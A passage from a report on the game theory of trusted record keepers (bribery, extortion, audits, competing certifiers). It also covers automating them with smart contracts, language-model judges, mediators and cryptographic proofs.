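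A keeper that double-crosses a client can charge the partner up to α − 1, the partner's gain from cheating. Suppose for now that the client recognises the betrayal and leaves for good. The keeper then loses F in every later period, which is worth Fδ/(1 − δ) today if the service costs little to run. It stays honest if

F ≥ (α − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

The fee therefore has an upper and a lower limit. It must leave clients enough of the gains from trade to keep them from cheating, and pay the keeper enough to refuse a bribe as large as the gain from cheating.

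| α | δ | Lowest fee that keeps the keeper honest | Highest fee that keeps clients honest | Can any fee work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.68 | yes |

No fee works if δ is below 2(α − 1)/(2α − 1), which is 0.67 for α = 2 and 0.92 for α = 7. Dixit notes that a monopolist would charge the upper limit, while a group that hired its own keeper would pay the lower one. A group that paid less than the lower limit would save money at first, but its keeper would take a bribe once someone offered one.

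These limits assume that clients can tell when the keeper has betrayed them. Dixit's fuller model includes dishonest strangers, who stay in the market for one period and always cheat. The keeper has no record of them and gives its clients no warning. A client whose partner cheats therefore cannot tell whether the keeper sold a false report or the partner was one of these strangers.

In Dixit's solution, clients leave a keeper only some of the time after a partner cheats them. When a client reports a loss, a random draw that both client and keeper can see decides whether the relationship ends. Leaving after every loss would punish honest keepers too. If one partner in twenty is a dishonest stranger, a client would leave an honest keeper after about twenty deals on average.

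Lowering the chance that a cheated client leaves saves more good relationships but gives the keeper less reason to stay honest. If the client leaves only one time in five, the keeper's expected loss from a betrayal falls to roughly a fifth. By a rough calculation with α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the lowest fee that keeps the keeper honest then rises from 0.11 to about 0.56. If the client leaves one time in ten, the fee would have to exceed 1, which is more than an honest deal is worth. Raising the chance reduces the fee clients are willing to pay, because they expect to lose the service sooner and to meet more partners who have already left it. Dixit recommends the smallest chance that still leaves a workable fee, but for some payoffs no such chance exists.

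A keeper that also punishes cheats sells protection instead of reports, so it has no false record to threaten anyone with. However, this enforcer needs a higher fee to resist double-crossing its clients, because letting a cheat go also spares it the cost and danger of punishing them. Clients can afford the higher fee because the threat of punishment already stops them from cheating, so the enforcer doesn't have to leave them any surplus. In Dixit's model, an enforcer may take more from traders than it adds to their income.

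### Judges paid by taxation

A community can tax its members to pay a judge instead of charging for each report. Kessinger and Plotkin study this arrangement in the donor's game, with a single public judge who applies stern judging. Help again costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient.

Members earn an average of (b − c)(1 − u) per round with a judge who errs with probability u, and nothing if they rely on private opinions. The difference is the largest tax they would accept, which is 1.9 when b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.05. Communities that already cooperate within smaller groups would accept less. The same formulas give a limit of 0.45 if groups agree internally about reputations and half of all dealings are within a group. Because these communities need a judge less, the judge will earn less and be cheaper to bribe.

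Let r be the actual tax as a share of this maximum. A community of 1,000 with r = 0.1 collects 0.19 from each member and pays the judge 190 per round. Members who evade the tax risk a bad reputation. An agent that otherwise cooperates gains nothing by evading it if the chance of detection is greater than r, or 10% in this example.

Now suppose that each round an audit catches a corrupt judge with probability a, and the judge then loses the job and that round's salary. The smallest bribe that tempts the judge is a times the salary, or 1.9 at an audit rate of 1%. Because the salary is the sum of N members' taxes, this bribe equals Na ordinary tax payments, or ten in this case. If Na is below 1, bribing the judge is cheaper than paying the tax.

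The most direct kind of corruption is to help nobody, pay no tax, and bribe the judge every round for a good reputation. Other members then always help the briber, who also escapes the judge's mistakes. To keep such agents out, the bribe must cost more than the tax by enough to cancel this second advantage. Kessinger and Plotkin find that cooperation is possible only if

Na > 1 + u/(r(1 − u)).

With u = 0.05 and r = 0.1, Na must exceed about 1.53. In a community of 1,000, an audit would have to take place about once in 650 rounds. Just above the threshold, however, cooperation survives only if help is worth enormously more than it costs. The required ratio is

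b/c > 1 + 1/((1 − u)(1 + (Na − 1)r) − 1).

| Na | Required b/c with r = 0.1 | Required b/c with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no ratio is enough | 6.3 |
| 2 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

(These figures cover only agents that bribe every round and use u = 0.05.)

In the community with b/c = 3, an audit rate of 0.5% gives an Na of 5, which is too low to deter bribery. A briber would pay 0.95 and keep 2.05, while an honest taxpayer keeps 1.71. Doubling the audit rate reduces the briber's payoff to 1.1, and bribery no longer pays.

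A better-paid judge needs fewer audits. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the smallest bribe that would tempt the judge five times as large, which more than offsets the heavier tax on honest members. But the heavier tax also gives members more reason to evade it, and the community would have to detect more than half of evaders. Appointing several judges doesn't raise the total bribe needed to corrupt them in this model, because they share the same revenue and each accepts a proportionally smaller bribe.

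Kessinger and Plotkin count only the current round's salary as the judge's loss. If dismissal also cost the judge all later salaries, the smallest bribe that would tempt the judge would be 1/(1 − δ) times as large, or ten times as large at δ = 0.9, and audits could be much rarer. A long appointment that a judge can lose at any time is therefore a better safeguard than a series of short ones.

The formula may also overstate the safety of large communities, because it applies to only one briber at a time. Ten agents could approach the judge in the same round and each offer a tenth of the required sum. If one audit would expose all ten bribes, the judge risks no more by accepting all ten than by accepting one. A single owner with ten Sybil identities could make the same ten offers.

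### Bribes paid only after detection

A more careful cheat refuses to help or pay tax, and bribes the judge only after the community has detected its tax evasion. In other rounds, it takes the reputation its conduct earns, which is usually bad. It pays less in bribes than an agent that bribes every round, but spends less time in good standing.

Catching more tax evaders can make this strategy more profitable, because an agent that is caught gets a chance to buy a good reputation that its conduct would seldom have earned. The table applies Kessinger and Plotkin's formula with u = 0.05, r = 0.1 and Na = 2.

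| Chance of detecting tax evasion | Required b/c |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 23 |

At 100% detection, the agent bribes every round, so the result matches the earlier table. If b/c is 2, better detection hurts these agents only when Na is above about 19, because the bribes then cost more than the reputation is worth. A community that cannot audit its judge well should therefore improve its audits before it spends more on catching tax evaders.

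A higher tax can also have opposite effects on the two kinds of briber. It helps against agents that bribe every round whenever Na is high enough for cooperation to be possible. Against agents that bribe only when caught, it helps only if Na times the chance of detection is above 1. Below that, the higher tax costs honest members more than it adds to the cheat's expected bribes.

### Rival keepers

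Competition among record keepers lets clients switch away from a corrupt one, but it also reduces the future income that a keeper would lose by being corrupt. The rival keepers considered here are neutral, meaning that they only sell reports and do not compete with the agents they record.

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) examines this conflict in a market for product certificates. A certifier judges a product's quality rather than a trader's past conduct, but a bribed certificate harms buyers much as a false good report does. Each period, a new producer offers a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers will pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and they discover the true quality only after using the product. If the true quality doesn't match the certificate, all later buyers stop trusting the certifier.

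At an honest price of p, only producers with a quality above 2p buy a certificate. Uncertified products have an average quality of p and sell for that amount. A producer with a poor product would therefore pay up to 1 − p for a certificate of perfect quality. Suppose that testing is free and that bribes lose no value on the way to the certifier. Honesty then requires

1 − p ≤ p(1 − 2p)δ/(1 − δ).

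The right-hand side is the certifier's future income from honest business. At δ = 0.9, any price between about 0.13 and 0.42 keeps a single certifier honest. At the lowest workable δ, about 0.854, the price has to be 0.29, which is higher than the 0.25 a monopolist would choose for profit alone. A higher price makes uncertified products more valuable on average and so reduces the largest bribe a producer would offer.

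When two certifiers share the market equally, each has half as much future business as a single certifier would, but producers offer each of them the same bribes. By a rough calculation, at δ = 0.95 the lowest price that keeps certifiers honest rises from 0.06 with one certifier to 0.12 with two. At δ = 0.9, no price keeps both honest. Strausz concludes that honest certification has economies of scale even when testing has none.

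Competition can still lower prices in his model. Certifiers compete to offer the lowest price at which buyers will trust them, and one ends up with the whole market. At δ = 0.9, the price would fall from the monopolist's 0.25 to about 0.13. Buyers benefit from rivals that could take over the business, provided those rivals do not divide it among themselves. Buyers must also understand that a certifier offering a lower price than this is likely to be corrupt.

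The same reasoning helps explain why producers use an outside certifier. If ten producers took turns selling and each tried to build its own reputation for describing its products honestly, δ would have to be at least 0.96. One certifier serving all ten can be honest when δ is 0.854, because it would lose the future business of all ten if it accepted a bribe from one.

Dixit reaches a similar conclusion about rivals that try to drive each other out. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a client has a 90% chance of staying in the market. If running costs are negligible, the keeper will refrain from extortion only if its own chance of surviving each period is at least 58%. If costs take half the fee, that chance must be at least 78%. Large profits attract challengers, who shorten the keeper's expected life, so honest keepers may be hardest to sustain where they would be most valuable. Dixit suggests that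 Russia in the 1990s may have had this problem. Keepers that coexist instead must share their records to warn clients about each other's cheats, and that cooperation could lead them to act as a monopoly.

Credit ratings provide some evidence from a real market. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the industry when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies' ratings became more generous as Fitch grew. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Strausz's model would predict this, but the finding does not show that the loss of future income was the cause. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings and can take their business to a more generous agency, which would also push ratings up.

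### Making false reports less valuable

The remedies above give a keeper more to lose. Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* suggests reducing the bribes instead. In its model, products are either good or bad, and a certifier earns the most from honest business by always revealing which. But a certificate from such a certifier is also the most valuable to a producer of bad products. If the certifier makes its reports less precise, buyers pay less for a certified product, so the producer offers a smaller bribe.

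Suppose a good product is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and uncertified products are always bad. With perfect reports, a certificate is worth 1. If one certified product in five is bad, a certificate is worth 0.8, and the largest bribe also falls to 0.8. The certifier's honest income usually falls too, but Pollrich and Wagner show that bribes can fall by more. Certifiers with a moderate discount factor may therefore be able to stay honest only if their reports are imprecise. A rule forcing them to reveal everything could then destroy the market.

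This remedy has a drawback for a record of conduct, because even an honest keeper would sometimes give cheats clean reports. The remedy is best suited to cases where fees and audits cannot be raised enough.

### How much each remedy deters

To compare the remedies, suppose a keeper has 1,000 clients who each pay 0.1 per period, its running costs are negligible, and δ is 0.9. With α = 2, a trader in good standing would pay up to 1 for permission to cheat a client. A known cheat, whom nobody would otherwise trade with, would pay up to 1.9 for a clean report. The table gives rough estimates of the keeper's expected loss from accepting one such bribe.

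| Arrangement | Keeper's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The cheated client recognises the betrayal and leaves | 0.9 |
| The same, with the fee raised to 0.25 | 2.25 |
| An audit has a 1% chance of exposing the keeper, and all clients then leave | 9 |
| The same audit, with the clients divided equally between two keepers | 4.5 |

At the original fee, repeat business alone does not stop the record keeper from taking either bribe. It does work against extortion, because the victim knows who is responsible and can refuse to pay. In this example, raising the fee to 0.25 is enough to prevent both bribes, but only if clients can recognise a betrayal. If they blame a dishonest stranger half the time, the record keeper's expected loss from taking a bribe falls to about 1.1, which is less than a known cheat would offer.

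Audits deter more because their findings reach every client, and they do not depend on victims working out what happened. They are also the only remedy here that becomes stronger as the keeper gains clients, since a keeper with more clients loses more if exposed. Ten bribes of 1 in the same period would still outweigh the expected loss of 9, so a busy keeper needs more frequent audits than would be enough to deter it from taking a single bribe.

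Someone must also pay the auditors and keep them honest. Kessinger and Plotkin's model omits the cost of audits and the possibility that a judge bribes the auditor. An auditor who checks a sample of reports against the original evidence does less work than the keeper, but can demand a share of every bribe the keeper takes. Publishing the evidence behind the sampled reports would let other people repeat the audit, but would also expose some clients' private dealings.

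## Handing the record keeper's job to software

Auditors cost money and can take bribes themselves. An alternative is to automate the record keeper, since a program can't be bribed and applies the same rule to every trader. But the people who write the program, supply its data and sometimes change it can be bribed as easily as a judge.

A fixed public program can keep the record, a language model can judge disputes, a mediator can make the traders' moves for them, and cryptographic proofs can replace some of the keeper's reports. These forms of automation relax different conditions, so a market may need more than one.

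### A fixed public program

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by rules that anyone can read. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) note in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that the creator of a smart contract no longer controls how it runs after deploying it.

A program that nobody can bribe does not need a fee large enough to deter bribery. With α = 2 and δ = 0.6, no fee in Dixit's model keeps both the keeper and its clients honest. The program could charge any fee that covered its running costs, up to the clients' limit of 0.33, and so support honest trade where a human keeper could not.

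The program can also collect fines by force if traders lock up deposits before each deal. It can take a cheat's deposit however little the cheat values future trade, whereas the law merchant had to keep fines low enough for cheats to pay them willingly. With α = 2, a deposit of 1 is enough to deter cheating at any δ.

Both advantages depend on the program having the right facts. It can check a payment on its own blockchain, but somebody has to tell it whether a translation was accurate or a parcel contained the right goods. A cheat would pay that person up to α − 1 for a false report, just as it would have paid the keeper. The ERC-8004 registries are programs of this kind, and reviewers filled them with fabricated praise even though the code ran as written.

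### Threats that carry themselves out

A program's ability to bind itself also helps extortionists. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats deploying a smart contract as giving up some of one's later moves. A player can make an otherwise empty threat believable by giving up the option of backing down.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a game in which one player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other can then set off a nuclear war that would destroy them both. Without a contract, the owner keeps the coin, because the other player would never carry out the threat. If the other player first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, the owner does best to hand it over.

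A record keeper's threat to make a false bad report works the same way. Milgrom and colleagues remark that a trader can call the bluff of a judge who is free to drop the threat. That tactic fails when the record keeper is a program that has no way to drop it.

The defence against extortion relied on traders expecting further demands, so an extortionist is most dangerous when it can reliably promise to stop. A smart contract can make that promise reliable by ruling out a second demand on the same trader. With δ = 0.9 and a query fee of 0.1, a trader would then pay up to 9, the entire value of good standing, to avoid a permanent false mark.

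To carry out such a threat, the extortionist must be able to put a false report on the record. A program that accepts only facts it can check does not allow this. But an operator or reviewer who can file reports at will could write a second contract that files a bad report unless the victim pays.

Victims can also protect themselves by committing first. The coin's owner would be safe if they had already deployed a contract that kept the coin whatever happened. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. The first contract can also punish the other player for deploying the wrong contract. A record keeper is usually running before its clients arrive, so the keeper normally has the advantage.

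Traders can threaten each other too. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published designs for escrow, in which a program holds the buyer's payment until the trade is complete. In one design, a seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer then loses a deposit. They call the other design Stackelberg resilient, meaning that its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit in advance, whatever order they commit in.

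A designer can test for this property quickly when there are two players and both see every move, but in general the computation is intractable. An escrow between one buyer and one seller may therefore be simple enough to check, while a whole market probably is not. The test should allow every player to commit, because Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a design which passes with more players able to commit also passes with fewer, but the reverse does not hold.

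All of this assumes that the program cannot be changed. But a contract can pass its work to a second contract and let an administrator replace the second one. The administrator can then rewrite the rules, so the conditions for an honest keeper apply to the administrator instead. Those conditions may be harder to meet, because one change could clear a thousand bad marks at once.

Removing the administrator also removes the means of repairing mistakes. One compromise is to require several administrators to approve each change and to publish it some time before it takes effect. Traders who object can then finish their current deals and withdraw their deposits under the old rules. This works only if the waiting period is longer than the longest deal and someone checks the announcements.

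### A language model as the judge

Fixed programs handle disputes about quality badly because somebody has to read the evidence. A language model can do this cheaply, which makes it easier to meet the law merchant's condition that the award must cover the cost of an appeal. In the law merchant example with α = 2 and Q = 0.1, an appeal that cost 3 would raise the lowest workable δ to about 0.87. If a language model cut the cost to 0.3, the lowest workable δ would fall to 0.53. Cutting the cost below 0.5 has no further effect, because the temptation to cheat then determines the lowest workable δ.

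Software that judges reputations is useful only if its judgments support cooperation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help someone, including the recipient's reputation. The models had to call the donor good or bad. The 43,200 prompts varied the wording, the kind of help, and the genders and regions suggested by the names.

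Every model except the small Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but their judgments of refusing them varied. Many models therefore fell between image scoring and simple standing.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who all accepted a single model's verdicts. Each agent helped everybody, nobody, or only good recipients, and agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and errors occurred 1% of the time. The table shows how often agents helped under four rules that differ only in how they treat bad recipients.

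| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | How often agents helped | Models near this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% | GPT-4o |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% | none closely; Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mix it with image scoring |

Newer and larger models in most families were closer to simple standing, so their verdicts would support more cooperation. But a model's position in the table does not fully predict how much cooperation it supports. GPT-4o produced little cooperation because it sometimes approved of refusing to help good recipients, while Grok 2 produced a lot even though it followed no clear rule about bad recipients. Occasional mistakes about good recipients, the easy cases, can therefore reduce cooperation more than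 inconsistent judgments about bad ones.

Llama 3.3 70B did best when everyone shared its verdicts, but cooperation fell almost to zero when agents formed separate opinions by the same rule. Stern judging has this weakness when opinions are private. A market that uses such a model should therefore have it issue one public verdict rather than let each trader consult a separate copy. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that the classic models often assume centralized monitoring. In its decentralized approach, self-interested language-model agents pass on judgments of each other through gossip.

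### Telling the judge what to aim for

The obvious way to improve a judge's verdicts is to add instructions to the prompt. Pires and colleagues tried four on a subset of the models:

- Universalisation: consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged this way.
- Empathising: consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- Signalling: consider whether the verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages refusal.
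- Motivation: remember that the verdict may affect whether others help, and aim to maximize cooperation.

The last instruction, to maximize cooperation, moved every model tested towards image scoring, a rule under which agents in the simulation helped only about half the time. Image scoring holds up better when agents form their own opinions, but that advantage is irrelevant with a central record keeper. Signalling made models less willing to excuse refusals to help, including refusals that punish a cheat.

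The other two instructions affected models differently. Empathising moved Phi-4 towards simple standing but Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning. Universalisation led Llama 3.1 8B to call the donor bad in every case, even for helping a good recipient. A designer therefore cannot assume an instruction that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

Wei and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their three-agent game with a common pool. They asked for 50 verdicts on each combination of action and standings. They called the two actions X and Y so that words such as "defect" would not influence the answers. Given only the rules and the reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every situation, much as under image scoring.

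Two longer prompts improved the verdicts somewhat. One described what the leading eight rules have in common. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation against free riders, and that holding back could be acceptable. With either prompt, the models approved less often of helping bad partners and more often of punishing them, especially when both partners were bad. But when exactly one partner was bad, the models approved of holding back in only a minority of cases. Successful rules in this game must approve of holding back in that situation, so Wei and colleagues describe the models as "overly forgiving".

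Both models were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may judge differently. A more important limitation is that both studies gave the models the facts. Neither tested whether a model could work out who had cheated when accounts conflicted, which is the part of the job that most needs a judge.

This suggests dividing the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model would decide only whether the donor helped. The code would then look up the recipient's standing and assign the donor's new reputation using stern judging, which needs only a four-entry table that code can apply without error. The model's moral preferences would matter much less, because the rule would come from the theory and not from the model. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

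Bias would remain a problem. In the study by Pires and colleagues, nearly all the models' verdicts varied somewhat with the names and, to a greater extent, with the kind of help involved. They varied more when the description was vague, as in "Liam needs help", than when it specified what the help was for. A trader who writes up a dispute could exploit this by choosing the wording. If the keeper uses a publicly available model, a cheat could privately test hundreds of versions until one produced a favourable verdict. A cheat cannot rehearse this way with human judges, although they can also be persuaded. The model's operator may also have its own interests, especially if it sells some of the agents the model judges.

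### Letting a mediator make the move

In some markets, a mediator needs no record. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) sets out the theory, and *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) explains it with a prisoner's dilemma. Each trader can delegate their move to the mediator or choose it themselves. If both delegate, the mediator acts honestly for both. If only one does, it cheats on behalf of that trader.

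With α = 2 and β = 1, this gives each trader a third option:

| | Honest | Cheat | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Cheat | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delegate | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating always earns more than honesty. It earns the same as cheating if the partner does not delegate, and 1 more if the partner does, so a trader never does worse by delegating. Two strangers who both delegate get the full benefit of honest trade in a single deal, even when δ is zero.

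The two traders also cannot both gain by changing their choices together. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong when no group of players can make a joint change that benefits all its members. Joint changes matter among software agents because one owner may control several agents. Tennenholtz reports that in any symmetric game with n players, a mediator can prevent profitable changes by groups of up to k players if n is divisible by 1 × 2 × ... × k. With 120 players, for example, a mediator can do this for groups of up to five. When n is not divisible by that product, such a mediator may or may not exist.

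A mediator that can only promise payments is much weaker. It can sometimes bring about the outcome it wants without spending anything, by promising rewards only for outcomes that the promise itself prevents. But Tennenholtz notes that this works only if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, and mutual honesty in the prisoner's dilemma is not one. With α = 2, the mediator would have to pay each honest trader at least 1 per deal, which is as much as honest trade is worth.

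Delegation works only when the mediator can make the honest move itself. A program can release a payment or send a file it already holds, but it cannot do a week of careful research for a trader who would rather do it badly. Mediators therefore suit simple exchanges, while markets for work still need a record of how good the work was.

If the mediator charges traders a fee whenever they delegate, each will avoid delegating unless they expect their partner to delegate too. The mediator may then end up with no users, like the law merchant whom nobody queries. Charging only when both delegate avoids this problem. With a fee of 0.1, delegating then earns 0.9 if the partner also delegates and costs nothing extra if the partner does not.

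### What happens when some agents refuse

In larger groups, a mediator can use the agents that delegate to it to punish those that don't. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant booking service. If one customer insists on choosing for themselves, the service sends everyone else to the same restaurant as that customer to crowd it. The threat works if everyone delegates. But agents that are still learning seldom all delegate at once, and until they do, the punishment hurts those that delegated as well as those that didn't.

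McAleer and colleagues propose a mediator to which each agent reports the action it would take and whether it delegates the decision. The mediator then looks for the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under their original choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, if two traders both report that they would cheat but delegate, the mediator has them both act honestly instead.

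In simulations with learning agents, this mediator produced higher payoffs than the punishing one, and more agents used it. The punishing mediator did about as well only in the smallest random games. This mediator was also safer when its assumptions about the agents' preferences were wrong, because agents stopped delegating to it and payoffs returned to roughly what they had been without it. However, it is less effective against free riders, since in games with more than two players an agent can sometimes do better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cooperation.

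### Training the mediator

In complicated markets, nobody can write down the best rule in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) instead trained mediators by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward defined by its designer. The agents learned at the same time, each to increase its own payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, rewarding the mediator for the total payoff of the agents that delegated was enough to get the agents to cooperate. Both agents cheated more than 99% of the time without a mediator, but delegated about 96% of the time when they had one. The mediator learned to cooperate for both agents when both delegated and to cheat when only one did, as in Tennenholtz's example.

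The same reward failed in the pool game that Wei and colleagues also used, with three agents and a pool that doubles. If two agents delegate, a mediator that maximizes only their total payoff contributes for both of them. Each gets 1/3, while the third agent contributes nothing and gets 4/3. The third agent would get only 1 if all three delegated, so it does not delegate.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints to the reward. An agent that delegates must do at least as well, on average, as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by delegating. Under these constraints, the mediator's best policy is to contribute only 75% of the time when two agents delegate. This lowers the third agent's expected payoff from staying out to 1, so it no longer gains by doing so. In training, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time.

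The table gives the average payoff, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Rewarded for total payoff only | With the two constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Without the constraints, the mediator was nearly useless in the larger groups. The games were simple enough that Ivanov and colleagues knew the best outcome beforehand, so the results are better evidence that the reward matters than of how well the mediator would perform in real markets.

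In another of their games, the mediator's reward also determines which agent benefits. The second of the two agents can also sacrifice its own payoff so that the first gets 5. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, for a total of 4. A mediator rewarded for the total therefore sacrifices the second agent, which learns never to delegate. With the constraints, the mediator learned to cooperate about 60% of the time and sacrifice the second agent about 40% of the time.

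Both agents then almost always delegated, and their total payoff was close to the maximum of 4.5. But the first agent got roughly 3.2 and the second about 1.2, only slightly more than the 1 it would have got if both had defected. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because nobody loses by delegating. A mediator can meet that standard while giving almost all of the gains to one agent, so agents have good reason to ask who chose the reward.

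Longer commitments make the mediator more effective. In a ten-round version of the pool game with three agents, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they had to delegate for all ten. A longer commitment lets the mediator offset an agent's loss in one round with a gain in another, but the agent has to trust the mediator for longer.

A mediator could betray that trust more directly than a record keeper can. A trader may ignore a suspicious report, but a trader who has delegated has already let the mediator choose its move. If the mediator follows a simple published rule, such as the one in Tennenholtz's example, traders can read the rule and confirm that it never cheats a partner who delegates. If the mediator is a trained neural network, there is no such rule to read, so traders would have to judge it by testing it or by its past conduct,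 and it would need a reputation of its own.

### Proof in place of trust

Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust a keeper, whether human or automated. *Scaling Trust*, a research programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists computations on encrypted data, proofs that a computation was done correctly, and binding commitments to particular actions.

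One project it funds is CCTI, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, which announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a grant of £2.4 million. In CCTI's example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims to have sound finances and low carbon emissions, but the records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI plans to bind data to its source, for instance with a digital signature, and then combine the signed data into a proof that supports the claim and reveals nothing else. The manufacturer's agent could confirm that emissions were below a limit without seeing the readings. CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise would not, and it is still developing ways for agents to assess the evidence.

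The main difficulty with a record of conduct is proving that nothing is missing. Suppose an agent has served 1,000 clients well and cheated 50. It could validly prove that it holds 1,000 signed receipts from satisfied clients while leaving out the cheated clients. This is the problem of erased records again, and confidential proofs may make it worse by hiding details that would have revealed the gaps. Cryptography changes the record keeper's job, but someone must still keep a complete list for the proof to refer to.

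The keeper can make its list much harder to falsify by regularly publishing a fingerprint of the whole record, a short number that changes if anyone alters any entry. It then sends each answer with a proof that the answer matches the latest fingerprint. A keeper that gives one client a false answer must either send a proof that fails or publish a false record that others can check against their own deals. The keeper signs its answers, so the client can show everyone the evidence.

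Published fingerprints address a weakness in Dixit's model, where a cheated client could not tell a corrupt keeper from bad luck and could punish the keeper only by leaving. In the earlier example of a keeper with 1,000 clients, if fingerprints raised the chance of public exposure from 1% to 10%, the keeper's expected loss from one bribe would rise from 9 to 90. Requiring each complaint to carry the signature of the client who made it would also make it harder for a keeper to extort money with false bad reports, though the keeper could still bribe a client or invent a fake one.

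Secure hardware provides a different kind of evidence by showing which program an agent is running. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the machine measures the software loaded into a protected area and signs the result. An attestation service, which may be a third party, then checks that the signature is valid and that the software is what the user expects. Users must still trust the hardware's maker and whoever runs the attestation service.

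These methods settle some claims about past conduct better than others:

| Claim about an agent | What a proof can establish | What still needs a person or another check |
|---|---|---|
| It has paid for 500 deals | The payments left its account | Whether there were other deals it didn't pay for |
| It has no unpaid judgments | The answer matches the keeper's published record | Whether the judgments were right |
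| It delivered the agreed file | The file matches a fingerprint agreed beforehand | Whether a file that nobody could specify in advance is any good |
| It runs a certain program | The software on the machine matches | Whether that program deals honestly |
| Its factory has low emissions | A particular meter signed the readings | Whether the meter was in the right place |

Proofs work best when the traders can state exactly what counts as performance before the deal. They help less with research, advice or design, where the buyer often can't assess the work until they see it. Disputes over such work still need a judge and a way to pay for one.

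Cryptography could nevertheless make an automated judge more trustworthy. A proof of computation could show that a verdict came from the published language model and the evidence both sides submitted, which would stop the operator from secretly substituting a different verdict. The proof would not improve the model's judgment. A model that rules against every refusal to help would still rule against traders who refuse to deal with a known cheat.

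## When a competitor runs the record

The record keepers discussed so far earn nothing from the trades they record, so they misuse a record only to collect a bribe or extort a payment. Many real keepers also compete with the agents they record. Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of the sellers it ranks, and airlines once owned the computer systems that travel agents used to compare flights. A company that makes AI agents could run a service that rates everybody's agents. Such a keeper can profit from a false report without a bribe or an extorted payment, because customers who avoid its rival may buy from the keeper instead.

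A keeper that cares enough about its future fees will refuse a bribe, because a bribe is a single gain. But a false report against a rival brings in extra business every period until somebody corrects it, which can take a long time. A patient keeper values that future income too.

### The value of a false mark

A simple example, invented for this report, shows how strong the temptation to lie is. A keeper competes with all N of its clients and earns a fee of e from each per period. If it falsely marks one of them as a cheat, it loses that client's fee but diverts business worth m per period to itself, so its income per period changes from Ne to (N − 1)e + m. If nobody can detect the lie, lying is profitable whenever m is greater than e. The discount factor does not matter, because the keeper gains m and loses e in every period.

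Now suppose that each period somebody exposes the lie with probability q, and that all the clients then leave for good. Honesty pays if

Ne/(1 − δ) ≥ [(N − 1)e + m]/(1 − δ(1 − q)),

or equivalently

q ≥ (1 − δ)(m − e)/(δNe).

With e = 0.05, m = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, q must be at least 1% for a keeper with 100 clients and 20% for one with five. The small keeper has fewer fees to lose, but it gains just as much by taking one rival's business. If a keeper falsely marks ten rivals among its 100 clients, and a single exposure would reveal all ten lies, q must be at least 10%.

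These figures assume that somebody can discover the lie for as long as the mark stands, but in practice evidence about an old deal may disappear. The table shows the lowest chance of detection at which the keeper stays honest, comparing a lasting mark with a single bribe of 0.5 that somebody might expose once.

| | 100 clients, δ = 0.9 | 100 clients, δ = 0.99 | 5 clients, δ = 0.9 | 5 clients, δ = 0.99 |
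|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bribe | 1.1% | 0.1% | 22% | 2% |
| False mark, detectable in every period | 1% | 0.09% | 20% | 1.8% |
| False mark, detectable only in the period when the keeper makes it | 9.2% | 8.3% | 71% | 65% |

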